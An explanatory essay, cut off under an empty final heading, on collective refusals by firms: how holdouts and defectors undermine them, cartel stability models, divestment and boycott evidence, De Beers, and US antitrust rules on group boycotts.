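# Collective refusal among firms and the problem of those who stay outside

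## What a collective refusal is and how outside supply weakens it

A collective refusal occurs when several firms decline to supply, buy or build the same thing, whether by agreement or by separate decisions. Drug makers have refused to supply prisons with drugs for executions, and soy traders have refused crops from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Some makers of synthetic DNA screen orders and turn away dangerous ones. Among artificial intelligence (AI) companies, some have declined police, military or Chinese customers, and in 2026 there was an attempt to slow the most advanced AI development together. Firms that refuse business usually have rivals who would take it. How far those rivals can undo a refusal depends on a few quantities, which can be combined in a short formula, and on what the refusing firms wanted to achieve.

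### Kinds of refusal and their aims

Two chemical companies that sign a pledge not to sell a certain pesticide have made an agreed refusal. The refusal is parallel if each company instead drops the pesticide after reading the same toxicology study, without consulting the other. A farmer who wanted the pesticide may see no difference, but the distinction matters to the firms because competition law treats an agreement among rivals far more harshly than separate decisions. Only an agreement also lets each firm make its refusal conditional on the others'.

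A refusal to sell tends to push the price up and sends the customer looking for another seller, while a refusal to buy pushes the price down and sends the seller looking for another buyer. A refusal to build resembles a refusal to sell, except that nothing is on the market yet.

A firm that joins the refusal is a participant. A participant that breaks the refusal is a defector, while a firm, or a whole national market, that never joined is a holdout. The customer can get the goods from either, but the remedies differ. Other participants can watch a defector, embarrass it or stop dealing with it, because it broke a commitment. A holdout has broken no commitment, and its own government may welcome the sales. Two quantities measure the problem holdouts cause: coverage, which is the participants' share of the relevant supply (or purchases) before the refusal, and leakage, which is the part of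 the withheld quantity that holdouts replace.

A refusal can have at least four aims: to deny the customer a product, to delay it, to raise its price, or to avoid taking part. It can fail at one and succeed at another. Suppose the makers of most of the world's surveillance cameras stop selling to a police state, and the firms that did not join need two years to build new factories and then charge a third more. The refusal has failed to deny the state cameras, but it has delayed them by two years and raised their price, and the participants have supplied none of the new ones.

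Of these aims, avoiding participation has a long history. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) traces responsible investing back at least to 1758, when the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of the Quakers required its members to give up slaveholding. The Quakers held slavery to be wrong in itself, so it would have been irrelevant to them that other owners would buy the slaves they gave up. The paper contrasts this with Trinity Church's attempt to stop Walmart selling magazines for automatic weapons. The church had no moral objection to Walmart as such but wanted the company not to facilitate mass shootings. Achieving that aim depends heavily on whether other shops sell the magazines.

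### How much the holdouts replace

Suppose that total use and the price in a market are both 1 before the refusal. Participants supply a share s, the coverage, and holdouts supply the remaining 1 − s. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one per cent. The elasticity of the holdouts' supply, e, is the percentage by which their output rises after the same price increase. Assume that supply and demand are straight lines, with d and e measured at the starting point.

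Now the participants withdraw and the price rises by some proportion x. Buyers want 1 − dx. Holdouts offer (1 − s)(1 + ex). The market clears when these are equal:

1 − dx = (1 − s)(1 + ex)

Solving for the price rise gives

x = s / (d + (1 − s)e)

Use has fallen by dx, which is

fall in use = sd / (d + (1 − s)e)

Holdouts have added (1 − s)ex to their output. Dividing that by s, the quantity withheld, gives

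leakage = (1 − s)e / (d + (1 − s)e)

Suppose participants hold 80% of supply and demand is fairly unresponsive, with d = 0.5. If holdouts cannot expand at all (e = 0), use falls by the full 80% and the price rises by 160%. If e = 2, holdouts replace 44% of what the participants withheld, and use falls by 44% (the two figures match only because of the numbers chosen). If e = 10, leakage reaches 80% and use falls by only 16%, though buyers still pay 32% more than before. A participant who cared about price might be fairly content with that last result, but one who wanted to keep the customer from getting the product would not.

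The effect of coverage is far from proportional, as the fall in use at other values of s shows, with d still at 0.5:

| Coverage | e = 0 | e = 2 | e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 98% | 98% | 91% | 70% |

When holdouts can expand easily, a refusal that covers half the market has almost no effect, and most of the effect comes when the last few suppliers join. This gives firms a reason to refuse together. Suppose ten equal firms make up the 80%, and e = 2. One firm refusing alone would cut use by 1.7%, while all ten refusing would cut it by 44%, about 26 times as much.

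Time usually works against the participants, because e grows. In the first weeks holdouts can do little more than add shifts and run down their stocks. Over a few years they can build plants and train staff, new firms can enter, and customers can test and approve new suppliers. If new plants can produce at the same cost as old ones and need no scarce inputs, output can expand almost without limit at a modest price rise. Demand also grows more responsive over time as buyers find substitutes, which helps the refusal. Only the ratio of e to d matters for the fall in use, so if both tripled, the fall would be the same. But for a good with no close substitute, d may stay small for decades while e goes from near zero to very large. The fall in use then moves from the first column of the table towards the last, and the refusal ends up delaying use rather than preventing it.

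The holdouts' new plants also remain after the refusal ends, so if the same firms refuse again ten years later, they may start with much lower coverage.

The formula assumes that participants leave the market. Many refusals single out one customer instead, and holdouts may then not need to produce anything extra. Suppose the refused customer takes 10% of world output and holdouts produce 20%. The holdouts can serve that customer in full by dropping some of their other buyers, whom the participants will be willing to supply. If the goods are interchangeable, the price hardly moves and leakage approaches 100%, even if holdouts are slow to add capacity. The refusal may do no more than leave the customer with some drawbacks from switching, such as longer shipping or equipment that fits less well.

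The same algebra applies to a refusal to buy, with buyers and sellers swapped. Coverage is the participants' share of purchases, the price falls, and holdout buyers take more because the good is cheaper. Suppose participants buy half of a crop, and growers cut output by one per cent for each one per cent fall in price. If the remaining buyers have an elasticity of 0.5, production falls by 40%. If their elasticity is 5, perhaps because they can feed the crop to animals in place of other feed, production falls by 14%.

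The formula is only a rough guide. Large price changes move a market far from the point where d and e were measured, and real curves are seldom straight. If holdouts sell a worse product, the quantity they replace overstates what the customer has recovered. A single large holdout may also limit its output to keep the price high, which would make leakage lower than the formula predicts.

### When one willing supplier is enough

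A country that wants ten million tonnes of steel needs many furnaces, so a holdout with only one will be of little help. Other buyers want one copy of a design, a single piece of software, or a batch of some chemical small enough to carry. A supplier with 0.1% of the market can meet that whole need even if the firms with the other 99.9% refuse to sell, so market share is a nearly meaningless measure of coverage in these cases.

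For such goods, a collective refusal works only if every supplier refuses. Suppose there are ten suppliers, and each refuses independently with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the customer finds a seller roughly two times in three even though each firm is very likely to refuse. With twenty such suppliers, the chance of a complete refusal drops to 12%. For ten suppliers to have a 90% chance of all refusing, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 99%.

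This result depends heavily on the assumption that the firms decide independently. If all ten follow the same rule or answer to the same public, their decisions will tend to match, and if they always match, the chance of a complete refusal is 90% again. An agreement or a shared standard can therefore help by linking decisions that would otherwise vary from firm to firm. But a customer who has been refused by nine suppliers may well offer the tenth much more money, making that firm less likely to refuse than the first was.

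### "If we do not, someone else will"

Firms that are asked to refuse often reply that a refusal would change nothing. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, made the same argument for Britain's defence industry in July 2002. If Britain stopped the industry, he said, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted from the Mirror in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*). The philosopher James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. In the form he considers, selling weapons to an oppressive regime can be permissible because the regime's victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale.

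Philosophers have discussed this argument since at least the 1970s. Jonathan Glover (1975) considered the scientist who works on weapons because someone else would do it otherwise. He observed that most people are not inclined to take this excuse very seriously, but that it is very hard to challenge, especially for someone who judges acts mainly or entirely by the difference in their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, applies the excuse to a job offer: it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but if you turn down the laboratory job, another chemist will take it.

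Applied to a firm, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If this firm refuses, another will supply the same thing.
2. So the outcome will be the same whether this firm refuses or supplies.
3. It is wrong to supply only if supplying makes the outcome worse.
4. So it is not wrong for this firm to supply.

Leakage matters to the step from the first premise to the second. That another firm will supply something does not mean that it will supply as much, as soon, as cheaply and as well. A refusal makes no difference to any of these only if leakage is complete, which in the formula above requires either buyers who will pay any price (d = 0) or holdouts who can expand without any rise in price (e infinite). For a single small firm, with s close to zero, leakage is e / (d + e). With d = 0.5 and e = 2 that is 80%, so a firm that withholds 100 units reduces total use by 20. With e = 10 it is 95%,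 and the reduction is about 5. These effects are small, and a manager might reasonably decide that they are not worth the lost profit. But the argument was supposed to establish something else, and if supplying 100 units was gravely wrong because of what the customer does with them, supplying 20 is probably wrong too.

When one supplier is enough to meet demand, a firm's refusal stops supply entirely if every other firm also refuses, and otherwise achieves nothing. If ten suppliers each refuse independently with probability 0.9, the other nine all refuse about 39% of the time. In those cases no other firm would sell, so the first premise of the excuse is false. A firm usually can't tell beforehand whether all its rivals will refuse, but it can see that the excuse gets weaker as more of them do. If all ten firms offer the excuse at once, each is relying on the others to make it true by selling.

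Christensen argues that the inconsequence argument will often fail to justify arms sales to oppressive and aggressive regimes, because such sales often do leave the victims worse off. This is an objection to the second premise, and it can succeed even against someone who cares only about consequences.

Other critics dispute the third premise. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, a piece of careers advice, applies the reasoning to work in harmful industries. For some jobs, it is very safe to assume that someone else would fill the post, so a person who takes it does much less harm. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objects that the argument has no moral limit to what it can justify, and mentions the idea of working for the Nazis in order to do the job less well than the next candidate. Someone who finds this conclusion intolerable probably believes that it matters who does the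 harm, as well as how much harm is done. On that view, a firm may have reason to refuse at any level of leakage, since its aim is to keep out of the business. This position is coherent, but a firm that holds it should not also claim that its refusal prevented any harm.

### The South African boycott

Refusals to hold shares offer a test of how far outsiders absorb what participants give up, because share prices can be observed daily. The campaign against apartheid was the largest case of its time. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders, and announcements by companies that they were leaving South Africa voluntarily. If investors expected the boycott to hurt, prices should have moved when the news came out. The study found little discernible effect on the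 value of banks and corporations with South African operations, or on the South African financial markets. It found weak evidence that institutional investors increased their holdings in companies that had left.

Broccardo and colleagues cite this finding as the classic evidence that divestment does not affect the value of its targets. It is consistent with near-complete leakage, since a share that one investor refuses to hold is worth just as much to another. But Teoh, Welch and Wazzan offer a simpler explanation, that companies had very little involvement with South Africa to begin with. A company that earns little of its profit in a country will not lose much value from a boycott of that country, whether or not the boycott works. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about leakage than it may first appear. It also concerns only financial markets, so it leaves open whether the boycott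 had political effects in other ways.

The record of consumer boycotts is more mixed. Broccardo and colleagues report a study by Friedman in which 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly achieved their organisers' objective. They also cite one study that found that sales of French wine in the United States fell by 26% after France opposed the Iraq war, and another that found evidence to the contrary. Other work they cite suggests that boycotts of corporations succeed mostly by damaging the target's reputation in the media, and much less by reducing sales. If that is right, a refusal with high leakage may still get results, provided people hear about it.

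### Exit versus voice

Broccardo and colleagues modeled when it helps to walk away from a harmful company (exit) and when it is better to stay and vote (voice). In the model, many identical firms each do harm h to the world. A firm can avoid the harm by paying a fixed cost k to become clean, which is worthwhile for society whenever h is greater than k. People differ in how much weight they give to the welfare of others when making decisions, from zero (purely selfish) to one (counting everyone else's welfare as much as their own).

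A consumer boycott works through prices. Clean goods must sell for k more than dirty goods, or no firm would bother to switch. When a share s of consumers will buy only clean goods, the price of dirty goods falls somewhat and the price of clean goods rises by the rest of the gap. Selfish consumers respond by buying more of the dirty goods, while boycotters pay more and buy less. As a result the share of firms that become clean is smaller than the share of consumers who boycott:

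share of clean firms = s − s(1 − s)k / (tN)

where t is the slope of the demand curve and N is the number of firms. If k/(tN) is one half, a boycott by 20% of consumers turns 12% of firms clean, and a boycott by 80% turns 72% of them clean. As with the leakage formula, the shortfall shrinks as coverage approaches the whole market.

Divestment follows the same equation, with the slope of the demand for shares in place of t. If that demand is nearly flat, other investors will buy the unwanted shares at almost the old price, and no firm changes its behaviour until nearly everyone has divested. The authors think demand for goods is likely to be steeper than demand for shares, which favours boycotts over divestment when demand for shares is nearly flat. They add that a boycott by workers may do better than one by consumers, especially where the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace.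 If the chemist in the weapons laboratory declines the post, another applicant will fill it, but if enough good chemists decline, the laboratory has to pay more or accept worse ones.

People who join a boycott give something up, so only those who put enough weight on others will do it. Broccardo and colleagues show that if even the most public-spirited person's weight, multiplied by h, is less than three quarters of k, then in the only equilibrium nobody boycotts and no firm becomes clean. Above that level there can be several equilibria, including one with no boycott and one in which every socially responsible consumer joins, because each person has more reason to join as more people do. A campaign that wins over one large participant may then bring in the rest, whereas below that level nobody else will follow.

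The paper's example is DuPont, the American chemical company, which in 1984 had to choose between releasing a toxic substance called PFOA into the Ohio River and incinerating it. Incineration would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm to society, but DuPont did not incinerate. If every firm faced the same choice, nobody would divest and nothing would change unless some investors valued a dollar of benefit to others at 4 cents or more of their own money. Now suppose that shareholders vote. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 owns about one hundred-millionth of the American stock market, and would lose 19 cents if DuPont incinerated. Anyone willing to give up 19 cents for a net social gain of $331 million would vote for incineration, and if a majority felt that way, the incinerator would be built.

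A shareholder vote binds the minority, so every shareholder bears part of the cost, including those who voted against, much as taxpayers do. When people boycott or divest instead, those who are unconcerned bear no cost. They even benefit, because the participants have made dirty goods and dirty shares cheaper.

Voice also has weaknesses. If most shareholders are purely selfish, a vote won't bring about a worthwhile cleanup, and exit does at least as well. A large shareholder may also vote the wrong way. The Bronfman family, with about 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million from incineration, so it would have had to care much more than a small investor to vote for it. The authors stress that this calculation is hypothetical and that they have no evidence the family was involved in the decision. An outside bidder can also buy a clean company for less than it would be worth dirty, reverse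 the policy and keep the difference, although takeover defences have made this harder in the United States. Exit can go too far, because a person's reason to join a boycott does not closely match the social benefit. In the model, boycotts can therefore force firms to clean up even when the cost exceeds the harm.

The model takes people's preferences as given, which the authors call its biggest limitation. They think exit is better than voice at spreading information and creating social pressure, because each new famous participant makes news, while a corporate vote makes news at most twice. The model also has many small investors and consumers rather than a few large firms, so it applies only partly to a refusal among companies. It still helps to show what a vote inside one company can and cannot do. A shareholder vote to stop selling a product binds everyone who owns that company, but not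 a rival with different owners. If the rival can expand, the company's own market share is s in the leakage formula.

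## What keeps participants from breaking a refusal

A participant can undo a refusal just as a holdout can, and the better the refusal works, the more a participant can gain by breaking it. In the earlier example, where participants hold 80% of supply and holdouts can expand moderately (e = 2), the price rises by 89%. Any participant could then sell to the customer again at nearly double the old price. If one supplier can meet the customer's whole need, the temptation is even greater, because the first firm to sell gets all the business.

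Economists have studied this temptation mainly in cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to raise prices by holding back output. The comparison with refusals is useful but imperfect, because members of a cartel earn more while it lasts, whereas firms that refuse a customer usually earn less.

### When it pays to leave

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out when a cartel holds together without any enforcement. In their model a fixed number of identical firms make the same product. Some of them, k in number, form a cartel and set the price that maximises their joint profit. The others take that price as given and sell as much as they like. Outsiders always earn more than members, because they get the same price and hold nothing back. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler on mergers, which have the same problem: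 their promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Members may stay all the same, because a firm that leaves also brings the price down. A cartel of k firms is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

outsider's profit with k − 1 members ≤ member's profit with k members

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

member's profit with k + 1 members ≤ outsider's profit with k members

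If the number of firms is finite, at least one size of cartel meets both conditions. One way to find it is to start with one firm and add others for as long as the next one gains by joining. The process stops either at a stable size or when the whole industry has joined.

However, the stable cartel may be tiny. In the paper's worked example, the only stable size is three whenever the industry has at least four firms. The example gives the following figures for an industry of ten, with price and profit under competition set at 100.

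| Firms in the cartel | Price | Member's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 101.0 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | 133.3 | – |

A member of the three-firm cartel earns 102.3 and would earn 102.0 if it left, so it stays. A fourth firm earns 104.7 outside and would earn 104.2 inside, so it does not join. In a cartel of ten, each firm would earn 133, but any one of them could raise that to 157 by leaving.

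These firms look only one step ahead, and each assumes that the others will stay put when it moves. Kamijo and Nakanishi show that relatively large cartels can last if firms are more far-sighted and the cartel can adjust its price to influence outsiders. A firm that expects others to follow it out has less reason to leave.

Internal stability is harder to achieve for a refusal than for a cartel. A cartel member still sells something at the higher price, but a firm that refuses a customer entirely earns nothing from that customer, however high the price goes, so it needs some other reason to stay in. Wanting the customer to go without may not be enough in a market with many suppliers, because a firm that defects profits from its own sales and still gets most of the benefit of the others' refusal.

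### A repeated game with a single sale at stake

When one supplier is enough, the first defection ends the refusal, and a firm has to weigh the immediate profit against the consequences in later periods. Suppose n firms could each supply the customer in full. As long as all of them refuse, each gets a value v per period from the customer going without. If one firm sells, it earns M in that period. The others then gain nothing by refusing, so they sell too, and the n firms share M in every later period.

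Let D be the discount factor, the weight a firm puts on money one period from now compared with money today. Refusing for ever is worth v / (1 − D). Defecting now is worth M + DM / (n(1 − D)). Refusing pays if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

v ≥ (1 − D)M + DM/n

With M = 100, n = 5 and D = 0.9, the threshold is 10 + 18 = 28. Each of the five firms must therefore value the refusal at 28 or more per period, compared with the 20 it would earn if all five sold from the start.

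Impatience raises the threshold a lot. At D = 0.5, which might describe a firm short of cash, the threshold is 60. It also rises if the customer is desperate enough to pay extra for the first sale. If the first defector earns 200 before the price settles back, a patient firm's threshold goes from 28 to 38. If a defector can sell in secret for five periods before its rivals notice and follow, the threshold is 53.

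A larger group lowers the threshold, to 14.5 for twenty firms at D = 0.9, because each firm can expect a smaller share once the refusal has collapsed. But all twenty must meet it, so the refusal depends on the firm that cares least. In price cartels, by contrast, a larger group strengthens the incentive to cheat. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) explains that each extra member shrinks every firm's share of the cartel's profit, while the gain from undercutting everyone else stays the same.

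If a holdout already serves the customer, the customer is no longer going without, so v falls to zero. A participant's only remaining reasons to refuse are private ones, such as its reputation with other buyers, staff who would resign, or the legal risk of making the sale. It will keep refusing if these are worth more to it than the share of M it could win from the holdout.

### Why refusing firms find it hard to punish

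The threshold of 28 assumes that the other four firms start selling once the refusal has failed, which leaves the defector with only a fifth of the business. If they object to the sale so strongly that they go on refusing, the defector keeps all the business and earns 100 in every period, so it will keep refusing only if v is at least 100. If just one other firm starts selling too, the threshold is 55. A firm therefore has more to gain from defecting when its rivals are all principled than when they are opportunists.

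Members of a price cartel can punish cheating by selling more, which they are happy to do. In one group of models that Levenstein and Suslow describe, members respond to suspected cheating with a price war, and the fear of one deters them from cheating. Surveillance camera makers that refuse to equip a police state cannot use this threat. They would have to flood that state with cheap cameras, which is what they wanted to prevent, so a rival thinking of defecting would not believe them.

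In the early 1980s, the marketing arm of the South African diamond company De Beers, the Central Selling Organisation, handled about 80% of the world's diamonds under exclusive contracts with producers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa solidifies diamond sway* (1983). Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, left the arrangement in 1981, complaining of a 20% handling fee, and gave three British and Belgian dealers exclusive rights for five years. According to Kretschmer's business school case study *De Beers and Beyond* (1998), De Beers then released stones from its huge stockpile at far below the market price. Zaire's revenue dropped dramatically, and it soon asked to come back. De Beers readmitted it on significantly worse terms.

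De Beers' sales probably contributed to Zaire's return, but reports from the time make it hard to say how much. The Economist's *Botswana's diamonds* (1982) reported that, a year after leaving the Central Selling Organisation, Zaire was still getting better prices than the organisation's for all its grades. Botswana had stayed, and its diamond revenue halved after De Beers cut prices and purchases. The Christian Science Monitor noted that the diamond market was in what people considered its worst slump in 50 years, which could have hurt a small independent seller even without punishment. Dillon (1983), in *Gem News*, cites a report that the new contract, which ran for at least two years, gave Zaire a fixed price whatever the free market did. That might have been fairly attractive in a slump, depending on the price.

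The punishment also depended on Zaire being small. Kretschmer puts its share of world production at under 3%, probably by value, since *An Economic Review of the Past Decade in Diamonds* (1988) lists Zaire among the four largest producers by weight, and Dillon reports that about 70% of its main mine's output was industrial stones. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had 20 to 30% of world production by Kretschmer's account, and De Beers reportedly offered it better terms when cheap Russian stones flooded Antwerp in 1984. De Beers also raised the prices it paid to loyal suppliers by 7.5% to stop them from following. The Australian producer Argyle left in 1996. Prices for its kind of stone fell sharply that year, but it was still selling independently two years later.

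Firms that object to a sale can still embarrass a participant that breaks the refusal or stop dealing with it, because neither requires them to supply what they object to selling. Competition law may, however, restrict a joint decision to stop dealing.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed the research on how long price cartels survive. Average duration in the larger samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, with about five years typical. Durations fell into two clusters, with many cartels breaking up in less than a year and many others lasting between five and ten. A few lasted decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one of the major producers would not cooperate. The De Beers cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down. None of the samples is random, and some consist entirely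 of cartels that prosecutors caught, which may differ from those they did not catch.

The review also looked at fifty cartel episodes in nineteen industries that historians and economists had studied closely. Entry by new competitors ended just over a third of the episodes. Bargaining problems, such as quarrels over dividing the market, ended about a quarter. War accounted for 15% and legal action for a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three episodes. In the larger samples, internal trouble accounted for a larger share of breakdowns, between 24% and 59%, but that category combines secret cheating with open disagreement.

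If refusals resemble cartels in this respect, holdouts should threaten them more than defectors do. But firms profit from staying in a cartel and lose money by staying in a refusal, so defection may well be more common in refusals than these figures suggest. Refusing firms don't have to quarrel over how to divide profits, but they can still disagree about which products and customers the refusal covers.

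The evidence on punishment is more encouraging for refusing firms. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. This may partly be reverse causation, since a cartel in trouble has more cheating to punish. It still suggests that being unable to start a price war hurts refusing firms less than the theory implies, because successful cartels seldom depend on price wars and concentrate instead on making cheating visible.

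### Catching secret sales

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated the whole problem of holding a cartel together as one of information. If breaking an agreement is profitable, someone has to enforce it, and enforcement consists mainly of finding out who has broken it. Suppose rivals have a probability p of hearing about any one secret price cut. If a firm gives the cut to n customers, the probability that they hear of at least one is

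1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of discovering a secret deal with any one customer is 1%, the chance of discovering at least one such deal is 63% with a hundred customers and 99.996% with a thousand. Stigler concluded that cartels often hold against small buyers while their members secretly undercut each other for the large ones. By this reasoning, a refusal aimed at a single customer is the hardest to police, because there is only one buyer to hear about and the chance of discovery stays at 1%.

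Rivals can also look for indirect evidence. A price-cutter must be winning business it would otherwise not get, so Stigler's basic test was whether buyers were changing sellers. The equivalent test for a refusal is whether the customer has the product. This is easy to check for a fleet of aircraft but may be impossible for a copied design. Even a customer that has the product may have got it from old stock, a reseller or a holdout.

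*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a game of dice to illustrate the difficulty of telling cheating from bad luck. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 loses 20. A fair die would produce a result at least that bad about 8% of the time, so the player can't rule out luck. If the player loses 400 rounds in 1,000, luck is no longer a serious explanation. Firms that sell to a customer every day build up such a record quickly, but for a contract that comes up once in five years there may never be enough data.

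Stigler treated governments as an exception to the problem of secret price cuts, because such cuts are nearly impossible when officials open sealed bids in public and announce each bidder's price. The same openness would expose a firm that broke a refusal to supply a government. But if a ministry keeps its purchases secret, a firm can break the refusal as discreetly as it could by selling to a private buyer.

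### Arrangements that help

Cartels have monitored their members in several ways. Some employed Fides, a Swiss company that collected each member's reports on orders, production and sales and sent back only the totals. The Sugar Institute, a body of American sugar refiners, acted as a kind of court where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. Refusing firms could hire an outside auditor to read their sales records, or admit inspectors to their premises, much as evaluators placed inside AI companies could check what those companies are building. In the repeated game, if a secret sale is discovered after one period instead of five, the threshold falls from 53 to 28.

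Control over distribution goes further because it removes the opportunity to cheat. Seven of the nineteen industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies sold through a joint agency, so members no longer set their own prices, and most of these seven were among the more successful cartels. Independent firms can get part of this effect by contractually forbidding distributors to resell to the refused customer. Firms already refusing one customer can credibly threaten to cut off a distributor who breaks the contract. De Beers used such threats against Israeli dealers who hoarded diamonds in the 1970s, first threatening to cut their allocations by 20% and then excluding them from its sales. Kretschmer credits these measures, together with a surcharge that De Beers could withdraw without notice, with bringing the dealers back into line.

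A conditional commitment changes what a firm gets by leaving. In the ten-firm example, a member earns 133 by staying in the full cartel and 157 by leaving, because the other nine carry on. If the members have agreed to dissolve the cartel as soon as anyone leaves, the defector earns only 100. A refusal can have a similar clause, but if a firm leaves anyway, the refusal ends and firms that objected to the sale are free to make it, which some may not want to do. A condition on starting avoids that difficulty. Firms might promise to refuse only once suppliers with 95% of the market have signed, so that none gives up business for a refusal too small to work.

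Payments between members can also keep a firm from leaving when it would otherwise lose too much. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less than its own. Participants in a refusal could likewise compensate the firm that used to sell the most to the refused customer.

A legal mandate replaces the firm's own reasons for refusing with a penalty for selling. If the penalty for a period's sales is 300 and the authorities catch half of them, the expected penalty is 150. A sole supplier earns only 100, so even a firm with v at zero would refuse. Levenstein and Suslow give examples of governments succeeding where firms had failed. Many accounts trace the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator, to the railways' repeated failure to keep their own agreements. Between 1933 and 1935,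 American industries adopted some 700 "codes of fair competition" under a federal law. One study of steel found that while the code was in force, producers whose sales dropped unexpectedly blamed weak demand rather than cheating by other producers.

Unlike a private agreement, a mandate binds holdouts inside the country as well as participants, but it may not bind producers abroad. State support also does not always keep new competitors out. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in the nineteenth century, sometimes with help from state regulators, and each attempt collapsed within a year or two because others could start making salt too easily.

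## When competition law allows firms to refuse together

Most measures that help a refusal last, from conditional signatures to shared auditors, require rivals to agree with one another, and competition law largely limits what rivals may agree to. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, the ban would cover most business contracts, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints. A company that loses a private suit pays three times the damage it caused. Prosecutors can also seek prison terms of up to ten years, although they mostly reserve criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets.

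An American court usually first asks whether the firms agreed at all. If they did, it decides how strictly to judge the agreement and what weight, if any, to give their reasons. The firms may also argue that their refusal was political expression or a safety standard.

### Whether the firms agreed

A company acting alone may refuse a customer for almost any reason. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), prosecutors accused a soap maker of setting its dealers' prices and cutting off those who sold for less. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the charges, holding that a manufacturer with no aim of creating or keeping a monopoly may choose its own customers and announce in advance whom it will refuse. A drone maker can therefore publish a list of governments it will never supply, and its rivals can read that list and publish their own.

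Announcing a refusal is riskier when the announcement invites others to join. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two linked chains of Texas cinemas sent the same letter to eight film distributors. He asked them not to supply their best films to cinemas that charged less than 25 cents for a later showing or put the film in a double bill. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew what the others had been asked. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the request among themselves, but the Court found an agreement because each knew that the plan depended on the others taking part and then went along with it. A distributor that imposed the terms alone would have risked losing business to the rest.

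A promise to refuse only if suppliers with 95% of the market also refuse is one of the better ways to sustain a collective refusal, but it is also about the clearest proof of agreement a plaintiff could find. A firm that wants the protection of *Colgate* has to be willing to refuse regardless of what its rivals do.

Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the large regional phone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The complaint quoted the head of one company as saying that moving into a neighbour's territory might be a good way to make a quick dollar but that this did not make it right. The US Supreme Court held that the complaint should not proceed. Each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and a plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible,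 beyond conduct that separate decisions would explain equally well. Plaintiffs therefore look for further evidence, such as meetings shortly before the firms changed course, or a decision that would have lost a firm money unless its rivals did the same.

Acting against its financial interest can be evidence that a firm coordinated with its rivals, but a firm that turns down a profitable customer on grounds of conscience does this even if it has never spoken to a rival. It helps if the firm can show its own reasons in writing, dated before its rivals' announcements.

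### How strictly the court judges the agreement

Under the per se rule, courts condemn some kinds of agreement without examining their effects or the reasons for them. They judge the rest under the rule of reason. Under this rule, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants may respond that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits. Plaintiffs seldom win under the rule of reason, so the outcome depends heavily on which rule applies.

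For a time, the per se rule seemed to cover all group boycotts, which are agreements among firms not to deal with someone. Klor's was a small appliance shop in San Francisco, next door to the department store Broadway-Hale. The shop alleged that Broadway-Hale had used its buying power to get ten national manufacturers and their distributors to stop supplying Klor's or charge it more. The defendants replied that hundreds of other shops sold the same appliances, some within a few blocks, so the public had lost nothing. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that such an agreement was illegal even if the victim was small and shoppers could replace everything they had lost.

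*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) narrowed the rule. About a hundred office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest ran a purchasing cooperative, which expelled one member without a hearing. The Court declined to condemn the expulsion automatically. It explained that the boycotts it had condemned before generally cut a competitor off from something it needed to compete. The firms behind them were often dominant and had no plausible claim that the boycott made the market more efficient. The expelled shop would have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential.

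A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court went further, saying it had limited the per se rule to cases where powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Most of the refusals discussed here don't fit that description. Camera makers who refuse to sell to a police state may want to stop it from buying elsewhere, but not so that they can take the business themselves. But the dentists lost even under the rule of reason. They had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, who used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Court didn't need an elaborate market study to find that this denied the insurers something they wanted and would probably have obtained from dentists who competed.

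A collective refusal can also fall under the per se rule as an agreement to reduce output, and this may matter more. Courts treat such agreements among rivals much like agreements to raise prices, since reducing output usually raises prices. Sellers who agree to withdraw a product from everyone therefore look much more like a cartel than sellers who agree to turn away one customer and keep competing for the rest.

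### Whether good reasons help

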